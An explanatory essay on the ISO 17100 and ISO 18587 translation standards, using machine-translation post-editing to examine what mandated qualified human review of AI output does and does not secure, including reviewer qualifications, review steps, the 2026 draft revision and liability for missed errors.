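# What translation post-editing standards reveal about mandating human review of AI

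## What are ISO 17100 and ISO 18587?

ISO 17100 and ISO 18587 are international standards for the people and companies that sell translation. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. It published ISO 17100 in 2015 and ISO 18587 in 2017. ISO 17100 covers translation by people, including who may translate a text and who must check the translation. ISO 18587 covers the work of people who correct the output of machine translation software. Machine translation is a form of AI, so the translation trade has had a written requirement for human review of AI output for more than nine years.

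Lawmakers have since written requirements of the same kind for AI in general. The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and puts its heaviest duties on the developers and professional users of high-risk systems. Among other requirements, people must be able to oversee those systems while they run. All such rules raise the question of what a requirement for qualified human review secures, and translation is a good place to study it.

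### Three texts on one desk

Machine translation (MT) is translation of text by a computer system, including large language models. In post-editing, a person called the post-editor corrects the machine's output. ISO's *Translation services* (2017), better known as ISO 18587, notes that a post-editor works with three texts: the source text, the machine's output and the final text. A translator works with only the source and the translation.

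The third text changes the nature of the job. For example, a German manual might contain the sentence "Sie müssen das Gerät nicht ausschalten", which means that you do not need to switch off the device. A system that mistranslates the verb might return "You must not switch off the device." The English is flawless, so anyone who reads only the English will miss the error. To catch it, the post-editor has to check the German, notice that the machine has turned an option into a prohibition, and write a new sentence. But if the machine is usually right, checking the German will usually reveal no error.

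ISO 18587 distinguishes full post-editing, which is meant to give a product comparable to human translation, from light post-editing, which is meant only to make the text comprehensible. The 2017 edition sets requirements for full post-editing and covers light post-editing in a purely informative annex.

ISO's *Translation services* (2015), which is ISO 17100, also defines separate terms for several human checks that an outsider would lump together. A "check" is a translator's look back over their own work. In "revision", a reviser compares the translation with its source text. In "review", someone reads the translation for its suitability without comparing it with the source. In "verification", the project manager confirms that the job's specifications were met. A review would probably miss the sentence about the device, and so might verification, unless the specifications happened to cover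 it.

### From EN 15038 to ISO 18587

Before either standard existed, a 2006 European standard, EN 15038, required someone other than the translator to revise each translation. ISO 17100 replaced it in May 2015 and extended this approach beyond Europe. ISO confirmed the 2015 edition in September 2020, meaning that the national bodies reviewed it and kept it in force.

Work on a post-editing standard was already under way by then. The project was registered in 2012, according to Crossley's *ISO 18587*, an article for the Association of Translation Companies (ATC), a British trade body. ISO published the standard in April 2017.

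The introduction to ISO 18587 openly states the commercial motive. Clients wanted translations faster and cheaper, and translation companies wanted to stay competitive. It also explains why people were kept in the process. No MT system had output that could count as equal to human translation, so ISO concluded that final quality still depended on human translators and their competence in post-editing. That premise is an empirical claim about the systems of 2017, before anyone was using large language models for commercial translation, but the requirement for human work does not lapse if the premise stops being true.

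ISO also decided not to regulate MT systems themselves. According to the introduction to ISO 18587, the systems were changing so fast that a standard for them might stifle innovation, or developers might ignore it. ISO 18587 therefore applies only after a system delivers its raw output, and doesn't cover how good that output is or how the system produced it. All of the requirements fall on the people who then work with the output, however many errors it contains.

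### What a requirements standard can demand

Both standards are voluntary, because ISO does not make law. A translation service provider (TSP), which can be a company, an in-house department or a single freelancer, takes on the obligations by claiming conformity or by signing a contract that demands it. The definition of "correction" in ISO 17100 counts a failure to meet a requirement only "when conformity has been claimed". Pressure to make the claim comes from customers. CertBetter's *ISO 18587 A Beginner Guide to Post-Editing of Machine Translation Output* mentions that clients ask about certification in tenders, though it is a vendor's page and so not a neutral source.

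Both documents are requirements standards, so an organisation can obtain a certificate of conformity and show it to clients, as Crossley explains for ISO 18587. A document that offers only guidance contains no requirements for an auditor to check.

In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement from which no deviation is permitted, and "should" marks a recommendation. Under ISO 17100, for example, a TSP *shall* keep a record of the evidence for the competence of its translators and revisers, while project managers *should* develop a basic understanding of the translation industry. A TSP that cannot produce the record fails to conform. It can still conform if its project managers know little about the industry, but it must document that they are competent to manage the work. A TSP has to meet every provision to conform, although its methods may vary with its size and the job.

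ISO 17100 separates "requirements", which come from standards or the law, from "specifications", which come mainly from the client or the TSP. A client may specify a glossary, a reading level or, in principle, a maximum number of errors per page. The standard requires the TSP to have a process that can meet such specifications, but does not set them itself.

A client who wants to know exactly what a certified supplier has promised will have to buy the standard. The reseller Intertek Inform charges £126 before tax for the 16 pages of ISO 18587 (*Translation services*, 2017). The official free samples contain the tables of contents, introductions, scopes and definitions of both standards. The ISO 17100 sample also covers the competences and qualifications of translators, revisers and others, but it ends in clause 3.2, on technical resources, before the clauses on translation, check, revision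 and verification. The ISO 18587 sample ends in the opening paragraphs of clause 4, before the post-editor's tasks and qualifications.

### Where one standard stops and the other starts

ISO 17100 excludes "raw output from machine translation plus post-editing" from its scope, and ISO 18587 applies only to content that an MT system has processed. But a note to the definition of "post-edit" in ISO 17100 complicates this division. According to the note, the term does not refer to a translator who sees and uses a machine suggestion within a computer-aided translation (CAT) tool.

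Most professional translators work in a CAT tool, software that cuts the source text into segments, usually sentences, and shows each one next to a field for the translation. The tool can fill that field from a translation memory, a store of previously translated segments, and many tools also offer a suggestion from an MT engine.

Two offices could use the same engine to translate the same 200-sentence contract and produce identical texts, yet have their work classified differently. In the first office, the project manager runs the whole contract through the engine, and a post-editor corrects 60 sentences of the output. In the second, a translator opens the contract in a CAT tool, accepts the engine's suggestions for 140 sentences and reworks them for the other 60. The first office has done post-editing, but going by the note, the second has done human translation with the help of a tool.

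The label matters in practice because ISO 17100 requires revision by a second person, while the table of contents of ISO 18587:2017 lists no clause on revision. A second person checks the contract in the second office because of how the machine's sentences reached the screen, even though the risk of a machine error is about the same in both offices.

ISO 18587 makes this distinction harder to draw. It takes its definition of "post-edit" from ISO 17100 but omits the note, leaving only "edit and correct machine translation output". The translator in the second office is arguably doing that 60 times.

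In *Planned Revision of ISO 17100*, Balbo reports on an April 2025 webinar at which the standard's exclusion of post-editing was among the likely topics for the revision. Some stakeholders want to merge the two standards because the distinction between post-editing and human work with CAT tools has blurred. Balbo also describes an unresolved debate about whether a machine-translated text needs one human or two. If post-editing is equivalent to revision, one is enough, because the post-editor has already examined the machine's draft. If post-editing is a way of producing a first translation, a second person still has to revise it. A similar question arises over whether a person working with an AI system is its user or its checker.

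### Both standards are under revision

The revision of ISO 18587 is further along. After a review in 2022, the responsible committee left the standard unchanged. Crossley reports that there was technically no majority for a revision, but plenty of support, and that the national experts began one anyway in October 2023. They wanted to replace "machine translation" with "non-human translation" to cover generative AI and large language models, but at first concluded that ISO's rules did not allow a new title and scope for an existing standard.

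The title still changed. The first committee draft, on which ISO closed comments on 27 September 2024, had the old title. The second, on which ISO closed comments on 29 March 2026, was called "Post-editing of non-human translation output". The next stage, the draft international standard, is ISO/DIS 18587:2026. DIN's *Translation services* (2026), the German standards body's notice of the draft, gives a public enquiry period from 11 September to 11 November 2026. Crossley had expected publication in October 2026, which falls within that period. According to ISO's August bulletin (2026), a draft at this stage needs approval from at least 75 percent of the national bodies that vote, and a confirmation vote on a final draft follows. The 2017 edition stays in force until ISO publishes a successor.

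The new title may change less than it seems to. The 2017 definition of machine translation, automatic translation of text between natural languages "using a computer application", already fits a large language model. Other changes in the draft could matter more:

- The word "full" has gone from the scope. The 2017 edition covers "full, human post-editing", whereas the draft's scope in BSI's *Translation services. Post-editing of non-human translation output. Requirements*, from the British standards body, is simply "human post-editing". Crossley, describing an earlier draft, writes that the distinction between full and light remains but that the customer's specifications guide the choice.
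- The table of contents in DIN's *Übersetzungsdienstleistungen* (2026) has a clause on revision and another on hybrid processes. A heading does not reveal whether revision is a "shall" or an option.
- A new clause and annex deal with suitability, that is, whether a given text should go through a machine and a post-editor in the first place.

The workings of the translation system remain outside the scope, as in 2017.

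The revision of ISO 17100 is at a much earlier stage. In June 2026, ISO's *Translation services* project page listed a second edition as an approved work item, newly registered in the committee's programme, with a draft from a working group. Balbo mentions a preparatory global survey with almost 200 responses and expects companies to have several years to adapt once the new edition is out. ATC (2026) reports that an April 2026 webinar presented both standards as changing to reflect AI-driven workflows. For now, companies are certified against the 2015 edition of ISO 17100 or the 2017 edition of ISO 18587.

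### A prescribed process or a prescribed result

ISO 17100 and ISO 18587 are process-based mandates, meaning they prescribe who must do which steps without setting a result to achieve. An outcome-based mandate sets a measurable result, such as requiring reviewers to catch nine out of ten serious errors. *ISO 17100 Four Required Workflow Stages Explained* (2026), by the auditor-training firm Audit Workshop, contrasts ISO 17100 with most quality management standards, which set goals and leave the method largely to the company. ISO 17100 requires translation, check, revision and verification, in that order. Crossley calls ISO 18587 "process-oriented" too.

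One phrase in ISO 18587 sounds like an outcome, the definition of full post-editing as work that yields a product "comparable" to human translation. But the definition includes no measure of comparability, and it doesn't specify which human translations to compare with, though they range from superb to unusable. A separate document, ISO 5060, covers judging the quality of translations, and Crossley notes that the revised ISO 18587 will refer to it. But ISO 5060 is guidance, as its subtitle in LINGUIST List's *Translation services Evaluation of translation output General guidance* shows, so a TSP cannot fail it.

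A client who buys full post-editing under ISO 18587 is entitled to a human post-editor with defined competences and to a project manager's confirmation that the job met its specifications. These process requirements do not guarantee that the post-editor will notice the errors. One reason is automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A post-editor who has just approved forty good sentences in a row may glance at "You must not switch off the device", find nothing wrong with the English and move on. The manual then still contains the error, even though every prescribed step has taken place.

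## Who counts as a qualified reviewer?

ISO 17100 and ISO 18587 both rely heavily on controlling who does the work. They list the skills that translators, revisers and post-editors need, and specify the evidence that a translation service provider must hold before it assigns a job. That evidence is a degree, years of experience in the trade, or a mix of the two, and does not include how many errors a person finds.

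### Translators, revisers and monolingual reviewers

ISO defines competence in ISO 17100 as the "ability to apply knowledge, experience, and skills to achieve intended results". Every translator must have six competences:

- **Translation:** understanding a text, dealing with the problems it poses and rendering it as the client agreed.
- **Language and text:** understanding the source language, writing the target language fluently and knowing the conventions of different types of text.
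- **Research:** finding the specialist knowledge that a text calls for, with suitable tools and without wasting time.
- **Culture:** using information about the values, behaviour and current terminology of both cultures.
- **Technology:** working with the tools and IT systems that support the translation process.
- **Domain:** understanding texts in a given subject field and reproducing their style and terminology.

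To catch the mistranslated switch-off instruction in the German manual, a translator would need at least linguistic competence, to know that "nicht müssen" means "not have to", and domain competence, to judge whether leaving the device on is plausible advice.

Competences are hard to observe, so ISO 17100 adds a test of qualifications. The TSP must obtain documented evidence that the translator meets at least one of three criteria:

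1. a degree in translation;
2. a degree in any other field, plus two years of full-time professional experience in translating;
3. five years of full-time professional experience in translating.

A first degree is enough, and part-time work counts as its full-time equivalent.

Amendment 1 reworded the first criterion in 2017. The 2015 text required a degree in translation, though a note allowed courses with another name, such as language studies, if they included translation training. According to the catalogue summary of ISO's amendment, the criterion itself now also allows a degree in linguistics or language studies, as well as equivalent qualifications with "significant translation training". This change mostly moves an allowance from a note into the requirement. The routes through experience stayed the same. The summary doesn't define "significant", and its wording leaves it unclear whether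 a linguistics degree with no translation training would qualify.

Revisers need everything that translators need, plus "translation and/or revision experience" in the domain of the text. Because of the "and/or", someone who has translated patents can revise them without ever having revised anything before. The clause sets no minimum length for the domain experience.

Monolingual reviewers, by contrast, must be specialists in the domain, with a relevant degree, experience in the field, or both, but they need no translation qualification and no knowledge of the source language. A cardiologist could review a Spanish leaflet about heart surgery without being able to read the English original. This makes sense because they read only the translation. An engineer reading the manual might find it odd that users must never switch off the device, but would need somebody else to check the German.

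Project managers, who carry out the final verification, can acquire their competence through a course, on-the-job training or industry experience. The clause on this competence does not mention knowing the source or target language.

The TSP has to keep evidence of these people's initial competence and a record of how they maintain it through continuing practice and regular updating "by training or other means". There is no minimum number of training hours, so an auditor can check that a TSP has a process for updating skills but has little basis for objecting that it provides too little training.

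### What changes when a machine writes the draft

Clause 5 of ISO 18587 covers the competences, qualifications and professionalism of post-editors separately. It lists the same six competences that ISO 17100 lists for translators and the same three routes to qualification, except that the years of experience can be in translation or post-editing. The *Introduction* to a journal issue on post-editing in practice summarizes this as a requirement for formal translation training, professional experience or both. It describes post-editors as experts in charge of a professional task, no longer as assistants to the technology.

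The routes qualify both translators who have worked for five years without using MT and people who have spent five years correcting MT but have never translated from scratch.

The standard gives less weight to knowledge of how machine translation goes wrong. It covers recognising typical errors and judging whether a sentence is worth editing in Annex A, which is about post-editor training. But ISO labels that annex "informative", so a translation service provider can ignore its training advice and still conform.

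Researchers who list the skills of post-editors give this knowledge more weight. Ginovart and Oliver collect several such lists in *The post-editor's skill set according to industry, trainers and linguists*. Doherty and Gaspari's 2013 list has eight skills, including knowledge of the particular MT system's weaknesses and speed in deciding which errors to correct or ignore. O'Brien's 2002 list includes knowledge of MT technology and even the programming skills to correct repetitive errors automatically. Two sources from the 1980s call for a positive attitude towards MT, which may help people tolerate the job but is an odd criterion for choosing someone to check the output. Depraetere analysed texts post-edited by students in 2010 and thought the students trusted the engine too much.

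Ginovart and Oliver conclude that neither industry nor researchers have agreed on what a post-editor's skills are. In 2019 they surveyed 66 language companies, 142 linguists and 54 university trainers. The three groups together rated the ability to identify errors in machine translation output among the top eight skills. The survey measured what people in the trade value, not whether the people they hire can identify those errors.

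### Qualifications in the 2026 draft

The draft of the new ISO 18587, which went to public enquiry in September 2026, moves the rules about people ahead of the rules about the process, as in ISO 17100. The table of contents published by DIN lists separate clauses for qualifications (4.3), competences (4.4) and continuing professional training (4.5). The first two each have one part for post-editors and one for project managers. The old heading "Professionalism" is gone.

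The annex on post-editor training is also gone. Its content may have moved into the requirements, though the headings alone can't confirm this. The part on post-editors' competences starts on page 13 and the next heading is on page 15, whereas all of clause 5 in the 2017 edition fits on two pages. If the content did move, auditors could check post-editors' knowledge of machine errors.

The draft has a clause on revision but no heading for revisers' qualifications. It might refer to ISO 17100 for these or cover them elsewhere. Crossley, describing an earlier version, writes that the updated standard reinforces the principle that only qualified post-editors should do the work. She attributes its closer match with ISO 17100 to the view that human translation and post-editing should achieve similar quality.

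### Do degrees and years of service predict good checking?

There is a reasonable case for using qualifications as a proxy for competence. Someone who knows no German can't find the error in the manual, however attentive they are, and a translation degree or several years of paid work makes it likely that a person knows both languages. Diplomas and employment records are also easy to check, even for an auditor who reads neither language. The EU AI Act requires human overseers to have "competence, training and authority", but it also leaves companies to work out how to show competence.

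Besides excluding people who don't know the language, the proxy is supposed to identify people who will notice errors in text written by another person or a machine. The evidence that it does this is less encouraging.

The most direct test that Ginovart and Oliver report is Yamada's 2015 series of post-editing experiments with students. Yamada measured how easy the students found the task, how much they edited and how good the final text was. None of these measures correlated with the students' course grades. Yamada concluded that post-editing requires different skills from human translation, although some may overlap, and that post-editors need specific training.

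I would not lean on this result too heavily.

Ginovart and Oliver's summary gives no sample size. More importantly, students on the same course would all earn the same degree, so comparing their grades does not show whether graduates do better than people with no training, or whether experience helps. The comparison does suggest that doing well on a translation course is different from being good at correcting machine translation, yet ISO 18587 accepts a translation degree as sufficient qualification for post-editing.

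A 2016 study by Daems and colleagues, also in the literature survey, supports this view. It compared 40 translation sessions with 40 post-editing sessions. Participants used similar resources, such as dictionaries and web searches, in both tasks, but solved more problems with them when translating. Research skill, one of the six competences, may therefore carry over only in part. But post-editing was faster and the final texts were no worse, so the difference did no visible harm. Sánchez-Gijón argued the same year that the two tasks need similar competences except those involving tools, which is closer to ISO's position.

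A translation degree may not include much practice in checking either. In *A Text-Linguistic Approach to Translation Standards*, Fidalgo looked at curricula and found that none of the three translation degrees at Portuguese public universities had a separate unit on revision, though lecturers could teach it within other units. But a graduate of these programmes meets the first criterion of ISO 17100 and, with some translation experience in the domain, can work as a reviser.

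Experience has a different weakness: a translator can work for a year and do very little post-editing. *The Professional Profile of a Post-editor according to LSCs and Linguists* (Ginovart Cid, 2020) reports on the backgrounds of the 142 linguists, who all did post-editing as part of their job. A quarter had no higher education related to translation, so they would have to qualify through experience. Only 17 percent had more than five years of post-editing experience, and for 62 percent, post-editing made up no more than a quarter of their translation work. At that rate, it would take at least 20 years to accumulate five full-time years of post-editing. Most of the experience a TSP can record for these linguists will be in ordinary translation.

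Ginovart Cid tried to allow for this by multiplying a score for years of post-editing (1 to 3) by a score for its share of the person's workload (1 to 4). Someone with six years' experience who post-edits a tenth of the time scores 3 and counts as "intermediate", while someone with ten months' experience who does almost nothing else scores 4 and counts as an "expert". Counting only years would reverse their order. The survey did not measure performance, so neither ranking has been compared with the errors these people catch. Respondents volunteered through professional groups and social media, so the percentages may not hold for post-editors in general.

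### Languages without translation degrees

Balbo reports that critics also call the requirements of ISO 17100 Eurocentric and unrepresentative of low-resource languages, meaning languages with few digital texts and language tools. Many of these languages also have little formal translator training. Even in Europe, such training can be recent. Portugal's first translation degrees date only from the early 2000s, according to Fidalgo.

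The other two routes are open to people without a translation degree, but they assume enough paid work to live on. Suppose a nurse translates health leaflets for five paid hours a week, into a language for which no translation degree exists. With a nursing degree, the nurse needs two years of full-time experience, which would take 16 years at that rate if a full-time week is 40 hours. Without a degree, the nurse needs five years of full-time experience, which would take 40. The nurse may well be the best available translator of those leaflets, but a TSP that wants to conform cannot give the nurse the job.

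A defender of the criteria could fairly reply that an auditor needs documents to inspect. If a TSP could simply declare its translators competent, the requirement would be meaningless, especially for languages that few outsiders can read. But the argument is weaker support for requiring these particular documents, since a marked test is a document too. A TSP could give the nurse a translation with known errors, have two speakers of the language mark the result and keep the paper on file.

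Under ISO 17100, that paper could serve as evidence of the nurse's competence, but even a perfect score could not replace the degree or the years of experience. A translation graduate who missed every error would still meet the qualification criterion. The planned second edition could change these requirements, which Balbo lists among the likely topics for discussion.

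## How thorough must the review be?

Once a translation service provider has found qualified people, it must take each text through a prescribed series of steps. ISO 17100 sets these out in clause 5.3, which fills two pages at most. ISO 18587 prescribes fewer steps for machine output and seems to require fewer people to compare the translation with its source.

### The steps in ISO 17100

Barros (2017), in *ISO standards and working processes at the United Nations language services*, paraphrases each requirement of the clause. Barros, a senior reviser at the UN, wanted to know how far its language services in New York already met the standard.

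The translator first produces a full translation. It must be accurate in meaning, use the client's terminology consistently, follow the conventions of the target language and any style guide, and suit the people who will use it. The translator sends any queries to the project manager.

The translator then checks the whole translation for omissions and for mistakes in meaning, grammar and spelling, and corrects them before handing it over. ISO 17100, *Translation services — Requirements for translation services* (2015), defines a check only as an examination of the translation. But a translator can hardly notice a missing sentence without looking at the source, so a check that finds omissions has to include some comparison of the two texts.

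Next, a second person revises the translation by comparing it with the source, correcting errors and confirming that the text suits its purpose. The reviser may retranslate passages, and the cycle can repeat until the reviser and the translation service provider (TSP) are satisfied with the quality. The reviser must also report the corrections to the TSP.

Monolingual review and proofreading take place only if the project specifications include them. A reviewer can recommend corrections or make them. A proofreader goes through the revised text before printing. Finally, the project manager verifies the job against its specifications, and the TSP must correct anything that does not meet them.

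Barros found that the UN, which was not certified, had a second person revise only the work of junior translators. Domain review was rare, and project managers did not verify compliance with specifications before delivery. Translators also had to use an in-house tool with machine translation built in, so a senior translator could accept a machine's sentence without a second linguist comparing it with the source. Treating seniority as a substitute for a second reader is a defensible way to use limited staff time, but ISO 17100 requires a reviser regardless of the translator's experience.

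### The steps in ISO 18587

*Services de traduction — Post-édition d'un texte résultant d'une traduction automatique — Exigences* (2017), the French edition of ISO 18587, requires translation service providers to have a process for deciding, before translation begins, whether a source text is suitable for machine translation and post-editing. They consult the client where appropriate. The stated reason is that results depend on the machine translation system, the language pair, the domain and the style of the text.

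All four factors are about how well the machine and the post-editor are likely to perform, not what happens to the reader if an error gets through. A patient leaflet written in short, formulaic sentences might look very suitable by these factors, even though a mistake in it could hurt someone.

ISO's 2026 draft may correct this. Its contents list shows a new annex on suitability that runs to about five pages, longer than the clauses on post-editing, revision and verification combined. The annex includes a table of questions for the analysis. Crossley, describing an earlier version, mentions more emphasis on risk assessment, so the questions may cover the harm an error could do. But the annex is informative, so a TSP could presumably conform without asking the questions.

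A TSP may also pre-edit the source text, which means rewriting it so that the machine translates it better. This is optional and often sensible. But if the pre-editor changes a number by mistake and the post-editor compares the output only with the pre-edited version, the two will match and the post-editor will miss the error.

ISO lists the purposes of post-editing as checking the machine output's accuracy and comprehensibility, improving the text, making it more readable and correcting errors. Accuracy here has to mean accuracy to the source, so the post-editor can't check it by reading the output alone. The standard's table of contents has separate headings for the objectives of post-editing, the requirements for editing MT output and the post-editor's tasks. A further clause, less than a page long, covers full post-editing.

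Post-editors can work on a fully machine-translated text or in an integrated environment that combines machine translation with a translation memory. The second setup seems to fit the translator with the CAT tool in the earlier contract example, which further blurs the line between the two standards.

Final verification, delivery and feedback follow post-editing, in that order. ISO 17100 also has a feedback clause, in which "corrective action" means finding out what went wrong and preventing a repeat. That helps with the next job, but it happens after readers have received the current text.

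### Light post-editing

The choice between light and full post-editing depends on what the text is for and what the client wants. A company with 3,000 customer emails in a language its staff can't read may only need to know which ones are complaints, in which case polishing the style of the translations would waste money.

The 2017 edition gives the light version only a one-page informative annex, so a TSP can't claim conformity for a light job.

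The goal of light post-editing is a text that is comprehensible but not necessarily correct. ISO's general clause lists checking accuracy as a purpose of all post-editing, but the definition of light post-editing omits accuracy. A client who orders light post-editing to save on stylistic editing may also get less checking against the source text, perhaps without realising it.

The 2026 draft keeps light post-editing in an informative annex, but adds a heading on types and levels of post-editing to the main clauses, in the chapter on client requirements. It also removes "full" from the scope. Together, these changes suggest that a TSP could claim conformity for a light job if the client had specified one, so the same certificate would cover two rather different services.

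### A wrong dosage line

Suppose a German patient leaflet contains the line "Nehmen Sie alle 8 Stunden eine Tablette ein" ("Take one tablet every 8 hours"), and the machine translates it as "Take one tablet every 6 hours." A patient who follows the translation takes four tablets a day instead of three.

The error could arise under either standard. A post-editor could receive it in the raw output, or a translator working under ISO 17100 could accept a CAT tool suggestion that contains it. The table shows which later steps could reveal it.

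| Step | Compulsory? | Involves comparison with the source? | Could it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator's check (ISO 17100) | Yes | Not by definition | If the translator looks back at the German |
| Revision (ISO 17100) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monolingual review (ISO 17100) | Only if specified | No | Only if 6 hours looks wrong in itself |
| Proofreading (ISO 17100) | Only if specified | No | Very unlikely |
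| Full post-editing (ISO 18587) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Final verification (both) | Yes | Not by definition | Only if the specifications call for a check of numbers |

The steps that don't compare the translation with the source can still sometimes catch the error. A pharmacist who reviews the English might know that this medicine is always taken three times a day. An alert proofreader could notice if the leaflet contradicts itself, for example by setting a maximum of three tablets in 24 hours a few lines later. But if 6 hours is a plausible interval and nothing else in the leaflet conflicts with it, the English contains no clue to the error.

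A "yes" in the last column means that the step puts both numbers in front of someone who can read both languages, though that person may not notice the problem. Under ISO 17100, both the translator, who had the German open when accepting the suggestion, and the reviser have a chance to notice it. Under ISO 18587, only the post-editor does, if the 2017 edition requires no reviser.

Light post-editing would do even less for this line, because "every 6 hours" is already perfectly comprehensible.

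A missed error can also spread. ISO allows for adding post-edited text to a translation memory, depending on the organisation's processes and the client's quality requirements. If the wrong line goes in, the CAT tool will offer it again when the next edition of the leaflet is translated. It will look like a previously approved translation, so the next person will probably be less suspicious of it.

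### One pair of eyes or two

The 2017 edition of ISO 18587 probably doesn't require a second person to check the post-editor's work. Its table of contents goes straight from the post-editor's tasks to final verification and delivery. It also lists competences and qualifications for post-editors but none for revisers, which would be an odd omission if every job needed one. But the standard does define "reviser" and "revision", so the words presumably occur somewhere in its clauses or annexes, where they may describe an extra service that a client can order.

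The draft's clause 7.3.4, "Revision", may change this, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it makes a second person compulsory. The separate heading is weak evidence, since ISO 17100 also gives separate headings to review and proofreading, which are optional. Crossley's remark that post-editing should resemble human translation in process as well as quality is evidence for a compulsory reviser, while the lack of a heading for revisers' qualifications is evidence against one. According to the notice of ISO's draft, the German public enquiry closes on 11 November 2026, and comments from the national bodies could still change the clause.

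So for now, a machine translation may involve only one person, while a human translation involves two. Whether this is a gap depends on whether post-editing counts as revision or as an unrevised first translation, which is the disagreement Balbo describes.

The case for treating post-editing as revision starts from ISO's definition of revision, a bilingual examination of the translation against the source. A post-editor does this with a text that somebody or something else wrote. Revisers also rewrite sentences, as post-editors do. ISO 17100 lets a reviser retranslate whole passages and doesn't require a third person to check the result. On this view, the machine does the translator's job and the post-editor does the reviser's. Adding another reviser would hold machine translation to a stricter rule than human translation, and use up much of the time and money that clients wanted to save.

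The opposing case rests on the difference between what a reviser and a post-editor receive. Under ISO 17100, a qualified person has already read and understood the source, translated it and checked the translation before the reviser sees it. A post-editor receives machine output and is the first person in the process who has to understand the source. ISO also defines a translator as a "person who translates", so no translator has worked on the text before the post-editor. If the post-editor discards a bad sentence and writes a new one, that sentence is ordinary human translation, and under ISO 18587 it may reach the client unrevised.

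The definition of full post-editing also supports this side. The product should be comparable to one obtained by "human translation", which ISO 18587 defines as translation performed by a translator, with no mention of a reviser. Read literally, full post-editing aims at the quality of a translator's own work, which under ISO 17100 must still be revised before delivery. This reading may be too strict, because ISO 18587 also defines translation as a "set of processes", which could include revision.

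The second case seems stronger, mainly because of the sentences that the post-editor leaves unchanged, which would include the wrong dosage line if the post-editor missed it. Two people have read the source of every sentence in a revised human translation, even those the reviser doesn't change, but only one person has done so in a post-edited text. The first argument can get to two readers only by counting the machine as one. That is reasonable where the machine is reliable, but it doesn't protect against the machine's mistakes.

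Suppose, for illustration, that anyone who compares the texts notices nine out of ten errors like the dosage line, and that a batch of leaflets contains 100 such errors. One person would miss 10. If a second person's lapses were unrelated to the first's, only 1 would remain. In practice the lapses will overlap, because an error that is hard for one reader to see is usually hard for another, so between 1 and 10 would remain. The number could be close to 10 if the second person trusted the first too much.

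None of this requires a second person for every job. A second reader for 3,000 customer emails would be a waste, and the suitability analysis could help separate emails from leaflets.

### What the steps leave open

Barros's paraphrase of clause 5.3 contains no minimum time for revision, no maximum error rate for the finished text and no required share of sentences for the reviser to compare. It describes the translator's own check as covering the whole text. Revision ends when the reviser and the translation service provider are satisfied, and two conscientious revisers could reach that point after very different amounts of work.

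Suppose two revisers check the same leaflet of 150 sentences. One compares each German sentence with its English translation. The other reads the English straight through and checks the German only when something sounds odd, which happens 12 times. The first has a good chance of catching the mistake in the dosage line, but the second will almost certainly miss it because the line doesn't sound odd. The first method fits the definition of revision better, but the definition doesn't require a sentence-by-sentence comparison, so the second reviser could honestly say that they had examined the translation against the source.

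The definitions in ISO 18587 don't contain such numbers either. They also don't specify whether a post-editor should read the German or the machine's English first, although someone who has already read "every 6 hours" may see what they expect in the German.

There are good reasons not to put numerical requirements in a standard that covers all kinds of text. A minimum time per page would be too long for a parts list and too short for a contract, and a reviewer could spend the required time without paying attention. An error limit requires someone to count the errors, and a simple count treats a missing comma the same as a wrong dose. If a client allowed one error per 1,000 words, a 1,000-word leaflet could pass with a wrong dose as its only error. Clients who know their own risks can write better limits into the specifications, but only if they know they have to.

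The goal of a product "comparable" to human translation doesn't settle how thorough the review must be. Testing for comparability would require human translations of the same text, judges who didn't know which version was which, and a decision on how large a difference to accept. ISO 18587's definition includes none of these, though the draft adds a short clause on evaluating translations. The leaflet might pass even a fair blind comparison, because human translators also mistype numbers, so a text with one wrong dose could be comparable to plenty of human work.

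### Machines that check machines

ISO said it kept people in the process because no MT system's output could count as equal to human translation. If that was true in 2017, machine output should need more people to check it than human translation does, but the post-editing standard seems to require fewer. The two standards are consistent only if post-editing already counts as revision.

MT has improved a great deal since then, but there would still be reason to review the output of a system that equalled a good translator. ISO 17100 requires a second person to revise even a good translator's work, because good translators make mistakes. If machines are now as good as people, their output need not be treated as inferior, but it should be revised for the same reason.

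The draft also covers checking by machine. The 2017 edition already had an informative annex on automatic post-editing, in which a program corrects the translation system's output. ISO's draft has a one-page informative annex on machine post-editing and adds another informative annex on machine quality estimation, in which a program predicts how good a translation is, typically without a human translation to compare it with. The scope in BSI's notice is still "human post-editing", so a TSP that left all the correcting to machines could not claim conformity.

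A program could still help a human reviewer. A simple one that compares the digits in the two texts would flag the mismatch between 8 and 6, as reliably on the ten-thousandth line as on the first. It would miss the same error if the German spelled out "acht Stunden". Quality estimation covers more kinds of error, but it could easily give the dosage line a high score, because the sentence is fluent and only one character is wrong. If the estimator was trained on data similar to the translation system's, it may also miss some of the errors that system tends to make.

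The greater risk is that such scores will determine how much a person reads. Suppose the program rates 120 of the leaflet's 150 sentences as good, and the TSP asks the post-editor to concentrate on the other 30. This might be an excellent use of the post-editor's time, but if the dosage line is among the 120, the post-editor may never compare it with the German. Whether the job would still conform depends on how the final text of the new standard words the post-editor's duties.

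## Who is responsible for an error that passes review?

Suppose the leaflet goes to print with "Take one tablet every 6 hours" instead of every 8, and the overdose makes a patient ill. The post-editor overlooked the number, the project manager confirmed that the job met its specifications, and a pharmaceutical company packaged the leaflet with the medicine. The two ISO standards specify who must ensure that the prescribed steps happen, but contracts and the law determine who owes the patient compensation, and that party may well be someone else.

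### Responsibility under the standards

Clause 3.1.2 of ISO 17100 gives a translation service provider "full responsibility" for ensuring that its subcontractors meet the standard's requirements. An agency therefore can't tell a client that the freelance reviser, not the agency, is responsible for a missing revision.

The clause covers only the requirements of the standard, not every mistake in the text. A reviser who compares the two texts and overlooks the 6 has arguably still carried out the required revision. The definition of "correction" in ISO 17100 supports this reading, since it lists an error in the text separately from a nonconformity with the standard. But according to Barros's paraphrase, the standard also requires the translation to be accurate in meaning, so an auditor could argue that a wrong dose is a nonconformity too.

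The contents list of ISO 18587 has no clause on subcontracting. The standard also has no normative references, so it doesn't incorporate the requirements of any other document, and Clause 3.1.2 doesn't automatically apply to post-editing. An agency that claims conformity presumably still has to meet the requirements whoever does the editing, but a client would be wise to put that in the contract.

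In both standards, the project manager is the only individual whose definition mentions responsibility, and that responsibility is "for the process". The definitions of translators, revisers and post-editors only describe what they do. The project manager may be unable to read either language, and the wrong dose can pass review even if they run the process perfectly.

Responsibility then depends largely on the agreement between client and TSP, which both standards cover in an informative annex. If the agreement requires every number to be checked against the source, the TSP has broken a specification and the project manager should not have confirmed the job. If it has no such requirement, the confirmation may have been correct. The agreement also states the purpose of the text. A client that orders a translation for its own staff and later prints it for patients has taken on much of the responsibility.

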